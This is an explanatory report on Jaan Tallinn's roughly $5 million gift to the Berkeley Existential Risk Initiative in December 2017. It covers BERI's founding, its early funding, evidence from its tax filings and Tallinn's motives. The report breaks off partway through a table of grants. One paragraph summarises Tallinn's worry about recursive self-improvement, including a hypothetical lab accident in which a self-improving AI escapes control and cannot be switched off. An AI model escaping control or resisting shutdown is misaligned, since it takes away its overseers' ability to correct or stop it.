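# Jaan Tallinn's 2017 gifts to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

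## What BERI was set up to do, and who ran it

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small US charity that gives practical help to people working on existential risks, meaning risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future prospects. Common examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had moved into AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm), founded BERI in early 2017. Jaan Tallinn soon became its largest early donor.

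Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer who worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and on Skype. He later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He gave BERI about $5 million in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice began and which relies mostly on BERI's own blog and reports. BERI had incorporated that February, and its first documented money came in much smaller sums from other funders.

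BERI is legally a public charity, according to its *Transparency* page, where it posts its official documents. Public charities draw their support from a broad public, so they are exempt from the stricter rules for private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company. Despite its name, BERI is not part of the University of California, Berkeley. Critch wanted it outside any university so that it could serve several research groups and move faster than a university department.

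### Why researchers wanted an outside charity

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, said they funded BERI because their impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. Their grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, gives no figures for this.

BERI did the hiring itself, using a method that a university can't easily adopt. It described the method in its 2017 grant proposal to Open Philanthropy. A researcher would come with a known gap, such as a conference with nobody to run the front desk. BERI's executive director would consult the charity's advisers and vet the task for its impact and its "replaceability" (roughly, whether somebody else would do it anyway). If the task passed, BERI would find a contractor and start that person on a small job, typically for two months, before offering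 anything larger. It expected to go through a few people before finding a good one, and it budgeted several trial periods for each role.

The proposal also argues that young academics advance by publishing papers, so nobody rewards them for cleaning up a software package or rebuilding somebody else's experiment in usable form. A contractor who hopes to work in industry does have a reason to do this work, because a finished product looks good to employers there. BERI could therefore pay contractors to do what a research group needed but its own members had little reason to do.

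BERI also hoped to improve morale. Its staff thought researchers who got quick, cheap help would feel that somebody believed in their work, and so be more motivated. They may be right, but the effect would be hard to measure.

BERI counted its few restrictions on what it could fund as an advantage, but a university's slow procedures exist partly to stop people from spending money badly. Without those procedures, BERI relied heavily on the judgement of its executive director and a few advisers. At its early scale, when it paid for event staff and web work, a bad decision would have cost very little.

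### The two jobs for CHAI

By the time of the proposal, BERI had finished or begun only a few projects. The two it described were both for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley that the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched in August 2016.

The first was CHAI's inaugural conference, held at short notice and outside business hours. University staff were unavailable to help with the setup, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, the administrator who assisted Russell, wrote in a testimonial that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone added that an outside partner who already knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could keep filling such gaps.

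The second was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, about to start a PhD at Berkeley, had built the site and maintained it herself. CHAI was trying to hire its own web contractor through the university, and in the meantime BERI lent it one. Anyone at CHAI could email the developer a request, and he usually finished it the same day. Milli wrote that he worked much faster than she had and needed almost no oversight, which left her more attention for AI research.

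The website illustrates BERI's case better than the conference does, because CHAI was already trying the normal route. CHAI had a job for a contractor and permission to look for one, but it was still waiting, and BERI removed that wait. The conference shows a narrower problem, which is that academic events often run outside university staff's office hours.

Neither job is strong evidence for the larger claim that such help speeds up research on existential risk. Both testimonials came from people who had received the help, and BERI collected them for a funding application. The proposal doesn't state how many hours either job saved or what it cost. The two jobs do show that the model worked at the scale of a weekend event and a website.

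BERI had more ambitious plans for CHAI. It wanted to hire engineers to work with CHAI on software for AI virtual assistants. CHAI expected this work to teach it something about keeping advanced AI in line with human values. The first role on BERI's list was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. The list also included a typesetter for papers, a Python developer and an illustrator. BERI also imagined eventually supplying nearly any amenity that a company gives its staff, including office snacks, ergonomic desks and travel booking.

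Like CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks, was interested in the proposal. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then its director of research, wrote in support and hoped that Oxford might benefit too. By December 2017, the institute reported that BERI had supported its AI safety lunch at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, in Long Beach, California.

### Mission, strategy and focus

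Accounts of BERI tend to conflate its mission, its methods and the first risk it worked on. The mission has hardly changed. In the 2017 proposal it was to improve human civilisation's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing", and the same phrase was on BERI's home page in 2026. Almost any charity concerned with the far future could adopt this mission, so it explains little about BERI's daily work.

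BERI's strategy was to provide practical help. In 2017 it offered researchers and advocates "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support", and it expected to work mainly with universities because many of the researchers were there. Its proposal mentioned possible grants for visiting researchers and money for workshops, but only near the end of a list of extras, and the budget went to staff and contractors. Little in the proposal suggested that BERI would announce a grants programme that September.

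BERI explained in a footnote that it was supporting only people who worked on AI safety at that point, because Critch and its other leaders had experience in that area, and that it might expand to other existential risks later. BERI did not argue there that AI was the largest risk. On his personal website, though, Critch writes that many researchers are shy of discussing extreme risks from AI, and that this leaves the subject neglected relative to its possible importance.

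Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, part of an online database of charity tax returns, describes the strategy rather differently. Its page covers BERI's 2017 Form 990, the yearly tax return in which US charities report their income, spending, officers and grants to the IRS. The mission given there is the familiar one, but BERI pursues it mainly by joining projects that matter for reducing existential risk and accepting "ethical and legal responsibility" for them. These risks come mostly from technologies that could endanger civilisation.

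Taken literally, the tax text describes a bigger undertaking than lending out a web developer. Under the proposal, researchers run their own projects with BERI's help, whereas in the tax text BERI shares responsibility for the project itself, including any harm the project does. The text also leaves the choice of dangers to research collaborators who have made existential risk both their career and their main intellectual interest. BERI would therefore rely on a small group of committed people, largely the same people it existed to help, to decide which work deserved help.

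The date of the text is uncertain, so it may not show that BERI changed its self-description within months of the proposal. Civic Intelligence displays the text beside the 2017 figures, but according to a notice on the same page, only summary financial data is available for that filing and the detailed programme rows are missing. The database may have attached a mission statement from a later return.

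The edit history of the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on BERI shows that the entry used the phrase about "ethical and legal responsibility" until July 2022, when a user named "sawyer" replaced it with a sentence about free services for university research groups. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Intellispect's copy of BERI's Form 990 for 2022 has nearly the same sentence as the replacement, so the older wording could come from any return between 2017 and 2021.

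Some circumstantial evidence supports an early date. According to Timelines Wiki, Critch published two posts about deserving trust on his own blog in February and May 2017, and drew on them that October in a post on BERI's blog about growth and ethics. Language about ethical responsibility would have fit his interests that year. Only the full 2017 return can show whether BERI used the phrase then. Until someone checks it, the phrase is best described as BERI's older wording, without a year.

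"Free" needs similar care. The word belongs to the 2022 texts, while in 2017 BERI called its help "inexpensive".

### Staff, board and advisers

When BERI asked Open Philanthropy for money, it had only a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors who helped with events and internal work.

The volunteer was Critch. By his own account, he finished a mathematics PhD at Berkeley in 2013 and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He then traded stocks by algorithm in New York for about a year. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, from 2015 to 2017, and worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. So in 2017 the head of BERI joined the staff of its first client. This surely helped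 him see what CHAI lacked, but it also made CHAI's satisfaction weaker evidence of the service's quality than that of a client with no ties to him.

Critch did not want to run BERI for long. The proposal explains that Critch, the executive director, was a full-time AI safety researcher who wanted to spend at most one day a week on management. BERI asked for money to hire a part-time deputy who might eventually replace him, a new operations manager to replace the current one, and a contract writer and editor. Later tax returns are consistent with this. Civic Intelligence's *Andrew Critch* lists his roles by tax year. For 2018 it shows him as unpaid executive director and board chair at 7.7 hours a week, about one working day. The figure for 2019 is 8 hours, and by 2021 he was president and chair at one hour a week.

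That list has no row for 2017, and the names of BERI's other directors that year have not been found. The database's record of the 2017 return has no leadership section, but Part VII of the complete return should list the officers and directors. BERI's application for tax-exempt status, Form 1023, should list the founding officers and directors. BERI links to that form from its transparency page, with a warning that much of it is out of date.

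BERI's 2022 return lists Critch as president and chair, Charles Jess Riedel as treasurer and Sawyer Bernath as executive director and secretary, but this does not establish who held those posts in 2017. Bernath was not yet running BERI then. *Sawyer Bernath*, a profile by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, dates his leadership from 2019 to 2024, after jobs in manufacturing, while EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates its start to 2020.

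BERI told Open Philanthropy that it consulted advisers on which tasks to accept, but the text of its proposal does not name them. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a list of conference biographies, described Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer of MIRI, as an adviser to BERI. MIRI had been among the first recipients of BERI's grants in September 2017, so it would be useful to know when Bourgon's role began and whether it involved grants. The biography gives no start date.

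### The first money

In March 2017 Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund, which Nick Beckstead then managed, pooled donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects. Its *March 2017* (2017), a payout report dated 21 March, records a grant of $14,838.02, which was all the money the fund had. The remaining $35,000 or so came from the EA Giving Group, another source of effective altruist money, and from a personal donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants after giving the money away.

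Beckstead's reasons in the payout report are candid and fairly thin. He thought the basic idea made sense and that BERI could support researchers faster than existing arrangements did. He knew Critch and believed Critch could make it happen. He also liked letting people try reasonable ideas, and he expected to be able to judge the results in a year or two. He had not checked much whether somebody else would have funded BERI, because he saw himself as a natural first funder to ask. These reasons are normal for seed money, and they amount to a bet on Critch, made when BERI was about a month old.

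The next request was about eight times as large. BERI told Open Philanthropy that it had roughly $50,000 available: about $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan that it had to repay within the year. It asked for enough to cover a year and a half:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff and operations | $162,490 |
| Contractors for the CHAI collaboration | $241,400 |
| Total of the main request | $403,890 |
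| Optional extra, for further contract work | $245,810 |

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, which covered BERI's main request but not the optional extra. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy valued BERI insofar as it could give CHAI services that the university struggled to provide, and thought it "plausible" that BERI could later do the same for other academic institutions. The endorsement was limited, since the grant was for a specific service to CHAI and the few people needed to run it.

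BERI acknowledged that it was still young and did not yet have a "robust track record", though it added in a footnote that its staff had substantial records at other organisations. It argued that it should get the money anyway because good contractors want some assurance of work, and it could not promise anyone a year of work without the funds to pay for it.

BERI said it could not easily predict what it would achieve, because it existed partly to react to needs as they came up. It proposed to treat its collaborators' satisfaction as a proxy for success, to the extent that it trusted its own choice of collaborators. It would also track the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and the hours its contractors worked. It would share these records with funders in confidence but not post them on its website. Open Philanthropy could therefore ask to see how well the service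 was working, but an outsider would have had to rely mostly on what BERI chose to publish.

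## What Tallinn gave in 2017, and what the tax filings show

The best public figure for Tallinn's giving in 2017 is about $5 million, which went to BERI's grants programme in December. Timelines Wiki takes the figure from BERI's activity update for that month. BERI's tax return can't confirm it, because the public version leaves out donors' names. The return does set an upper limit on what he could have given, and BERI's later returns help narrow the range.

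### What a Form 990 discloses

BERI reported revenue of $8,278,780 and expenses of $668,662 for 2017, according to Civic Intelligence. Because 2017 was its first year, the difference of $7,610,118 was also its net assets at the end of the year. That was enough to last more than eleven years at its 2017 rate of spending. The December gift explains most of the surplus, because BERI had almost no time to spend it before the year ended.

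A charity's public Form 990 shows its total contributions, and an attachment, Schedule B, lists the largest contributors' names, addresses and amounts. The IRS receives the full list, but a public charity, unlike a private foundation, can leave the names and addresses out of the public copy. In Civic Intelligence's copy of BERI's 2021 return, every donor field in Schedule B, including the amounts, is marked "RESTRICTED".

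BERI's own copy of the 2017 return may be more useful. A charity that releases its return on request may black out contributors' names and addresses, but it generally has to leave the amounts visible unless an amount would identify the donor. BERI's 2017 Schedule B could therefore show an entry of about $5 million with no name beside it. That entry, together with the December update, would settle the size of the gift.

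BERI also lists donors on its transparency page. The list names only people who have given permission and combines everyone else in an "all others" line for each year. It sometimes names the adviser of a donor-advised fund, or the person who controls a private foundation, instead of the legal donor. Money Tallinn sent through an intermediary could therefore still appear under his name.

BERI warns that the list is meant more for transparency than for technical accuracy, and that BERI may add donations some time after receiving them. The list may therefore not match the tax return exactly, but an exact figure from the list would still be better than any estimate from the return.

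### How much could have come from Tallinn

Subtracting other known donors' gifts from BERI's 2017 revenue gives a rough ceiling on what Tallinn gave that year. Those gifts were the Open Philanthropy grant, $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and other early funders, and two gifts of $100,000 that BERI received in December.

| 2017 money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $8,278,780 |
| Open Philanthropy | −$403,890 |
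| Long-Term Future Fund and other early funders | −$50,000 |
| An anonymous donor | −$100,000 |
| Casey and Family Foundation | −$100,000 |
| Left for Tallinn and all unnamed donors | $7,624,890 |

This ceiling is probably too high. Schedule A of the 2021 return, which covers public charity status, includes a five-year table of gifts. The table lists $7,552,565 for 2017, $726,215 less than BERI's revenue that year. Starting from the lower number leaves about $6.90 million for Tallinn and the unnamed donors.

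The return contains no explanation for the gap. Interest can't account for it, since BERI earned only $109 in investment income in 2017. The 2018 gap is even larger, at $969,373, but from 2019 onwards the gifts and other income add up to revenue almost to the dollar.

The missing $726,215 has a few possible explanations. Schedule A leaves out profits from selling assets, certain fees for services, and "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts that would distort the calculation. BERI may also have corrected its early accounts later. If the missing money was an unusual grant, it could have come from Tallinn, and the ceiling would go back up to $7.62 million.

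Both ceilings assume that BERI recorded all the other gifts as income in 2017. It probably did so for the Open Philanthropy grant, even though the grant was meant to cover a year and a half. By 2021 BERI used accrual accounting, under which a charity normally records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. If BERI recorded some of that grant in 2018, both ceilings would rise by at most $403,890.

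Subtracting the December gift from the lower ceiling leaves roughly $1.9 million with no named donor. Some of it probably paid for BERI's first grants. BERI announced its grants programme on 25 September 2017 with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. According to Timelines Wiki, the Future of Life Institute got another $50,000 in October, and in November BERI approved $20,000 for a conference on AI, ethics and society. These grants total $270,000, all before the December gift.

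BERI's other documented money couldn't easily have covered the first grants it made, because the early gifts were too small and the Open Philanthropy grant was for other purposes. Unless BERI was promising money it didn't yet have, it must have found another donor by September. Tallinn is the obvious candidate, because he was funding the same programme three months later. But Timelines Wiki doesn't list who paid for the first grants, so this is only an inference.

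Writers may also come across the figure "over $7 million", which comes from the EA Forum entry on BERI and covers everything Tallinn had given by July 2022, not just his 2017 gifts. The edit history shows that "sawyer", presumably Bernath, added it on 20 July 2022, in the same edit that replaced BERI's older self-description. Until then, the entry's list of funders had left out Tallinn, although he was BERI's largest funder.

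The entry's figures are at least plausible as a set. They total about $17 million from all funders by July 2022. BERI's revenue was $15.56 million from 2017 to 2021 and another $6.86 million in the whole of 2022, so that total is about right.

The entry doesn't split Tallinn's total by year. If he gave all of the unexplained $1.9 million in 2017, his gifts that year would total about $6.9 million, nearly everything he had given by 2022. He could equally have given $5 million in 2017 and the rest over the next few years. The defensible wording is therefore "about $5 million in December 2017, and possibly more that year".

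### Whether the gift was restricted, and what form it took

Timelines Wiki describes the two $100,000 gifts in December as "unrestricted" and Tallinn's as a donation to the grants programme. This suggests that BERI could spend the smaller gifts on anything within its mission but had to use Tallinn's for grants. So perhaps only a third of the $7.6 million BERI had at the end of 2017 was available for its own staff and services.

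The wording doesn't prove that the gift was legally restricted, though. A donor can tell a charity how he hopes it will use his money without binding it to do so. The balance sheet in the full 2017 return should separate restricted from unrestricted net assets, as the later returns do. At the end of 2021, $1,900,588 of BERI's $2,372,706 in net assets carried donor restrictions. If the 2017 balance sheet lists about $5 million as restricted, the gift was very likely restricted.

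It is also unclear whether any of the money came in cryptocurrency. A charity that receives more than $25,000 in non-cash gifts has to file Schedule M, which lists the kinds of property and their value. BERI's Schedule M for 2017, if it filed one, would show this, and the audited 2017 accounts that BERI links to might too.

The gaps between revenue and gifts in 2017 and 2018 are consistent with BERI having received an asset and sold it at a profit, since the profit would count as revenue but not as a gift. They are equally consistent with the more ordinary explanations. No source records Tallinn giving BERI cryptocurrency in 2017.

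### The public support test

One very large donor can put a charity's status as a public charity at risk. Under the rules BERI uses, a charity normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public to keep that status. The IRS measures this over the current year and the previous four, so that one unusual year doesn't determine the result.

Gifts from governments and from most other public charities count in full as public support. Gifts from a person, a company or a private foundation count only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the five years. The calculation is:

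public share = (gifts that count in full + every other donor's gifts, each up to the 2% cap) ÷ total support

A big gift therefore lowers a charity's public share, because all of it counts toward the total but only a small part counts as public support. A charity whose share falls below a third can still qualify with as little as 10% if it shows in other ways that it serves and appeals to the public. If it fails that test too, it becomes a private foundation, which pays a tax on its investment income and faces stricter rules on its grants and its dealings with donors.

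New charities get five years before the test applies. On its 2021 return BERI ticked the box for a charity in its first five years, so it didn't have to report a percentage. It filled in the other numbers anyway:

| Five years, 2017 to 2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total support | $13,860,694 |
| Most that one capped donor could count for (2%) | $277,214 |
| Gifts above the cap | $8,546,404 |
| Public support | $5,304,535 |

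If Tallinn gave $5 million in his own name, only $277,214 of it counted as public support. The test's cap is based on the total in Schedule A, which is lower than BERI's full revenue of $15.56 million, a figure that would give a cap of about $311,000.

BERI's public share works out at 38%, so it would have narrowly passed even without the grace period. About $2 million more from Tallinn over those years would have brought the share down to a third.

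The amount above the cap also helps check the December figure. Donors who went over the cap must have given at least $8.8 million across the five years, which is the excess plus one donor's allowance. BERI received only $6.3 million in gifts from 2018 to 2021, and much of that came from other public charities, whose grants are normally exempt from the cap. The page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on Grantable, a database of grants collected from tax returns, lists about $3.1 million from such charities in 2020 and 2021 alone.

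So the capped donors gave at most about $3.2 million after 2017, and at least $5.6 million of their money must have arrived in 2017. Even if Open Philanthropy was one of them, the others gave about $5.2 million that year. These figures are approximate, because the charities in Grantable's list may use different accounting years from BERI's. They also don't show that the money came from one person. But they fit a direct gift of about $5 million from Tallinn very well, and would be hard to explain if that gift had come through a public charity and counted in full.

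### Tallinn's remark about his share

In a public conversation in San Francisco in 2018, an interviewer asked Tallinn where money for AI safety would do the most good. He mentioned BERI but said he couldn't easily give it more because his share of its funding would become too large. He added that it might help if other people joined him.

Tallinn probably had the public support test in mind, though he didn't mention tax rules. The test would explain why he wanted other donors and not just a smaller role for himself. Each new donor's gift would count as public support, at least up to the cap, and so make room for more of his money.

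The worry is reasonable. BERI received about $8.25 million in gifts over 2017 and 2018. If Tallinn gave $5 million of this in his own name, BERI's public share for the two years was at most 41%. If he also gave the unexplained $1.9 million, the share was under 20%.

The 2017 gifts never threatened BERI's status in practice. BERI was still in its grace period in 2018, and the first test it had to pass, in 2022, covered the five years starting in 2018, just after the December gift. But anything Tallinn gave in 2018 or later would have counted against BERI in that test, so he still had a reason to hold back.

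He may also have had a simpler reason. A charity that depends on one donor is in trouble if that donor loses interest, and it may find it hard to disagree with them. The remark fits this concern too, and he could easily have had both reasons.

BERI passed the test easily, with a public share of 83.3% for 2022 and 86.8% for 2023, according to its 2023 return. Grantable shows that about three quarters of BERI's gifts in 2022, $5,165,300, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that hosts donor-advised funds, so the high public share isn't evidence that thousands of people had started giving.

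The legal donor of a grant from a donor-advised fund is the charity that hosts the account, so the grant normally counts in full even if one rich person recommended it. In December 2017, the IRS said it was considering a rule to trace such grants back to the person behind them. Grantable lists the 2022 grant's purpose only as "Public Safety" and doesn't show whose accounts the money came from or how many there were.

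## Why Tallinn gave, and why he used BERI

Tallinn explained his giving at some length in the 2018 conversation in San Francisco where he worried about his share of BERI's funding. He was speaking in hindsight, to a friendly audience that included Critch. By then he had supported work on existential risk for about ten years, so his concern about AI alone can't explain why he gave much more from 2017 on, or why he gave it through BERI.

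### Why he gave to this cause

Tallinn was first persuaded by an argument about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own design. The mathematician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, but Tallinn came across it on the blog Overcoming Bias, in posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a system that became better at this work than its designers could build a better system, which could build a better one still. If each round made the next one faster, the system might escape human control before anybody reacted. Tallinn's example was a lab accident in which researchers experiment with meta-learning (training a system to get better at learning), the system starts to improve its own learning, and they find they can no longer turn it off.

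The argument depends heavily on each round of improvement speeding up the next. Improvements might instead get harder to find, or have to wait for slow experiments and scarce hardware, which would give people time to step in. Tallinn didn't discuss these objections, but he called the scenario only "one possible way" for things to go badly wrong.

By 2018 he had added a second scenario that needs no sudden takeoff. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might produce systems as capable as humans that still couldn't understand themselves well enough to redesign themselves. Humans would then no longer be the best planners, and he expected that to make the world unstable, even though no single lab would lose control overnight. He found this scenario messier but plausible, and said he missed having one crisp idea of what might go wrong. He had recently funded a project in Berkeley to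 reconcile the competing views.

Tallinn checks arguments like these the way a programmer checks code, looking for a bug and giving the argument some probability if he can't find one. This standard is generous, because an argument about something nobody has yet seen can be wrong without containing an obvious mistake. He had some protection against vague arguments, since he wanted them specific enough that a machine could potentially follow them.

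He also compared AI with other dangers. He thought synthetic biology was almost as serious, because it is cheaper and easier to use for destruction. But people can use intelligence to control it, and he wasn't sure they could do the same with AI.

*He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune profile, traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind. Tallinn's own account is the better guide to what convinced him, though the investment may well have made the worry more vivid.

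He still makes Good's argument, but with much more urgency. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI was growing exponentially more capable because it was helping to build more AI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He wanted a halt to training and expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans failed to keep control. In 2018 he had spoken only of an "unknown deadline", so the later forecast doesn't show what he believed when he made the 2017 gifts.

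### Why he gave much more from 2017

Tallinn said that he had contributed to between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over the previous decade, and that in 2017 he decided to scale up. He gave a reason that he himself called "half-joking":

1. Human-level AI has a very significant chance of ending the human economy.
2. If the economy ends, money becomes worthless.
3. He should therefore spend his money before that happens.

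The first premise is the most doubtful. Tallinn admitted that something like the human economy might continue, but he didn't see why it would. It might continue because people keep control of AI and go on owning things and trading. Money could then buy more than it does now, because AI would make many goods cheaper. So the premise relies on his pessimism about controlling AI.

The second premise is safer. Money is useful because somebody will sell things for it, and this is especially true of cryptocurrency, which has no other use.

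The conclusion also needs a date. A donor who waits a year earns a return, *r*, but runs a risk, *p*, that the money becomes worthless in the meantime. If a dollar does equal good in either year, waiting is better on average when:

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *p*) > 1

If money earns 7% a year, a donor does better to wait unless the yearly risk of it becoming worthless is above about 6.5%. A 50% chance of that happening within ten years is roughly 6.7% a year, which only just favours spending now. Over twenty years, the same 50% chance is about 3.4% a year, and the donor should wait. Tallinn gave no dates, so we can't tell from his argument whether spending now was better than waiting.

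His worry about AI supports a stronger argument than his half-joking one. Most of the work of making human-level AI safe has to be done before such AI arrives, so it needs funding before then, whether or not the economy survives. This is also a reason to donate the money, whereas the half-joking argument would equally justify spending it on himself.

### The case for waiting

Tallinn would have made more money by waiting. In January 2018 he gave the London AI company Faculty 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, worth about $434,000, according to Kahn. By Tallinn's figures, Ether never fell below $2,100 in 2024, so the same coins would have been worth at least $735,000 that year. His investment in Anthropic did far better. Its co-founder Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, and the stake has since made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из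 своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026).

Tallinn's only answer to the case for investment returns was that there is no point in maximising money that is about to become meaningless. Nobody in 2017 could have counted on such returns. Early grants can also produce returns, for example when a researcher trains others, but these are harder to measure than gains from holding Ether.

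A donor might also wait for better information. Tallinn's experience only partly supports waiting, because a decade of discussion had left him with more hypotheses and more uncertainty. A donor can also learn from small grants which groups do good work, which he wouldn't learn by keeping the money. Tallinn's habit of starting small therefore partly answers the objection, though he didn't present it that way.

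The objection he came closest to conceding was that there are too few good projects. In 2018 he said the field had much more talent than before, which would have given him more to fund. But in a reply under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) that appears to be his, he wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

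Good projects were not scarce at the scale of Tallinn's actual giving, however. In another comment on the same post, he described money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for him, as "ridiculously contested". SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is stronger evidence, since competition alone could mean many weak applications. It recommends grants beyond the $34.92 million expected from Tallinn's round that year, so the people who vetted the applications thought more money would be useful. The field could probably have used tens of millions of dollars more, though not a billionaire's whole fortune in two years.

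None of this explains why he changed course in 2017, since he had known the argument about self-improving AI for years. He may have done so because he had become much richer. The price of Bitcoin rose more than tenfold that year, and he told Kahn that by 2020 he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. How much he held in 2017 isn't known, so this is a guess, but it would explain the timing better than the half-joking argument does.

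He gave Faculty the Ether directly because selling it first would have created a tax bill and left less to give. He made that gift a month after his large gift to BERI, which makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that BERI also received cryptocurrency.

### Whether he acted on the argument

In 2020, Tallinn announced a five-year giving commitment in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. For the two years shown below, he set his minimum giving at 20,000 times the lowest price of Ether that year. His promised giving therefore rose with Ether's price, but using the year's lowest price meant that a brief spike would not increase what he owed.

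Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) that he had comfortably beaten the minimum, and he did so again in 2024:

| Year | Lowest price of Ether | Minimum he had promised | Grants he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $51 million |

These totals are meant to cover "endpoint grants", which go to the groups doing the work. The 2021 figure includes $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on to others, but Tallinn would have exceeded his minimum without it. The 2024 figure leaves out another $2 million for overheads and software.

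Tallinn's giving grew from about $5 million for BERI in December 2017 to ten times as much in 2024, but the increase doesn't show that he felt more urgency. Between 2021 and 2024, his grants rose 2.3-fold while Ether's lowest price of the year rose 2.9-fold. Measured at those prices, his grants fell from about 30,600 Ether to 24,300.

He wasn't trying to spend everything, either. Kahn cites an estimate that put his fortune at $900 million in 2019, and $51 million is less than 6% of that. When a commenter on the 2024 overview asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest before time ran out, the reply was that he had none and that his timelines were "quite uncertain". This is reasonable for someone who thinks money might lose its value at an unknown date, but someone who expected that very soon would presumably spend faster.

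Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended. He made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists more for 2026, some alongside the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 2026 he had helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The average of at most half a million dollars per project is consistent with how he had always given.

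### Why he went through BERI

Tallinn's strategy was to keep the field diverse. When he met smart people who shared his aim of reducing existential risk, he gave them seed money. If they stayed, grew and did productive work, he gave them more. This let him avoid betting everything on one theory of AI risk, which suited him because he had several. But the strategy may end up favouring groups that are good at running organisations, since it is much easier to see whether a group has lasted and grown than whether it has made progress on preventing extinction.

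Tallinn supported "almost entirely nonprofits". He reasoned from computer science that a system optimising for two targets won't get the best result on either, so a company that wants both profit and a better world has to trade one against the other. He was also sceptical of companies that planned to turn fundamental AI research into a commercial advantage, which he said almost never worked. He compared them to a startup that proposed to do the same with fundamental physics.

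But he made an exception for Faculty, a company he already partly owned when he gave it the Ether. He hoped that its work on making AI easier to understand would help with more powerful systems later. Anthropic is a bigger exception, because it combines AI research with a business, and it has been very successful commercially. Its success shows that a for-profit investment can leave a donor with much more to give, though it doesn't refute his worry about mixed motives.

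BERI was one of dozens of organisations that fitted Tallinn's preference for nonprofits, but he wanted its help with his own giving. In 2018 he said he had been working with Critch to see how they could "institutionalize" him. BERI was started to help institutions that worked on existential risk, and Tallinn approached it thinking that perhaps it could help him too. Critch joked that Tallinn qualified because he was like an institution.

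By this account, Tallinn was BERI's client as well as its donor. Open Philanthropy had paid BERI to provide staff and contractors for CHAI, whereas Tallinn wanted an organisation that could help him give away more money than before. This fits with his December gift being recorded as a donation to BERI's grants programme. It may also explain why BERI announced that programme in September 2017, only months after a proposal that barely mentioned grants. But he didn't say when he first approached BERI, so the programme could have come before that.

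Tallinn needed such help. A donor who supports 10 or 20 groups can get to know most of them personally, but that becomes difficult with hundreds. Even in 2022, he wrote that SFF's selection process alone couldn't handle the amount he might have to give if the price of Ether held up.

None of this explains why he chose BERI. He could have given to the Long-Term Future Fund, asked Open Philanthropy for advice, or hired his own staff. BERI was tiny, so he can't have chosen it for its size, and it had almost no experience of making grants.

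Personal ties may have mattered more. According to another reply under the 2024 overview, apparently also from Tallinn, almost everybody who knew about AI safety was in the San Francisco Bay Area when he became interested in it, so he found his collaborators there. BERI was in Berkeley, and Critch had worked at MIRI, which Tallinn also funded. BERI was also new enough to adapt to his needs. These are plausible reasons for choosing BERI, but he didn't give them in 2018.

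## What the money paid for, and how the grantmaking left BERI

Tallinn's December gift was for BERI's grants programme, so it paid mainly for regranting, in which an intermediary chooses the organisations or people who receive a donor's money. Under the service model that BERI (2017) had proposed, BERI could replace a contractor who did poor work. A regranter has much less control, because the recipient decides most of what happens after receiving the grant. The regranter mainly contributes its judgement about who should get the money.

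Regranting also moves money much faster. In January 2018, BERI made a single grant about twice as large as what Open Philanthropy had given BERI for a year and a half of work.

### The grants up to spring 2018

Timelines Wiki lists nine grants to organisations in the programme's first six months or so:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $100,000 | |
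| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
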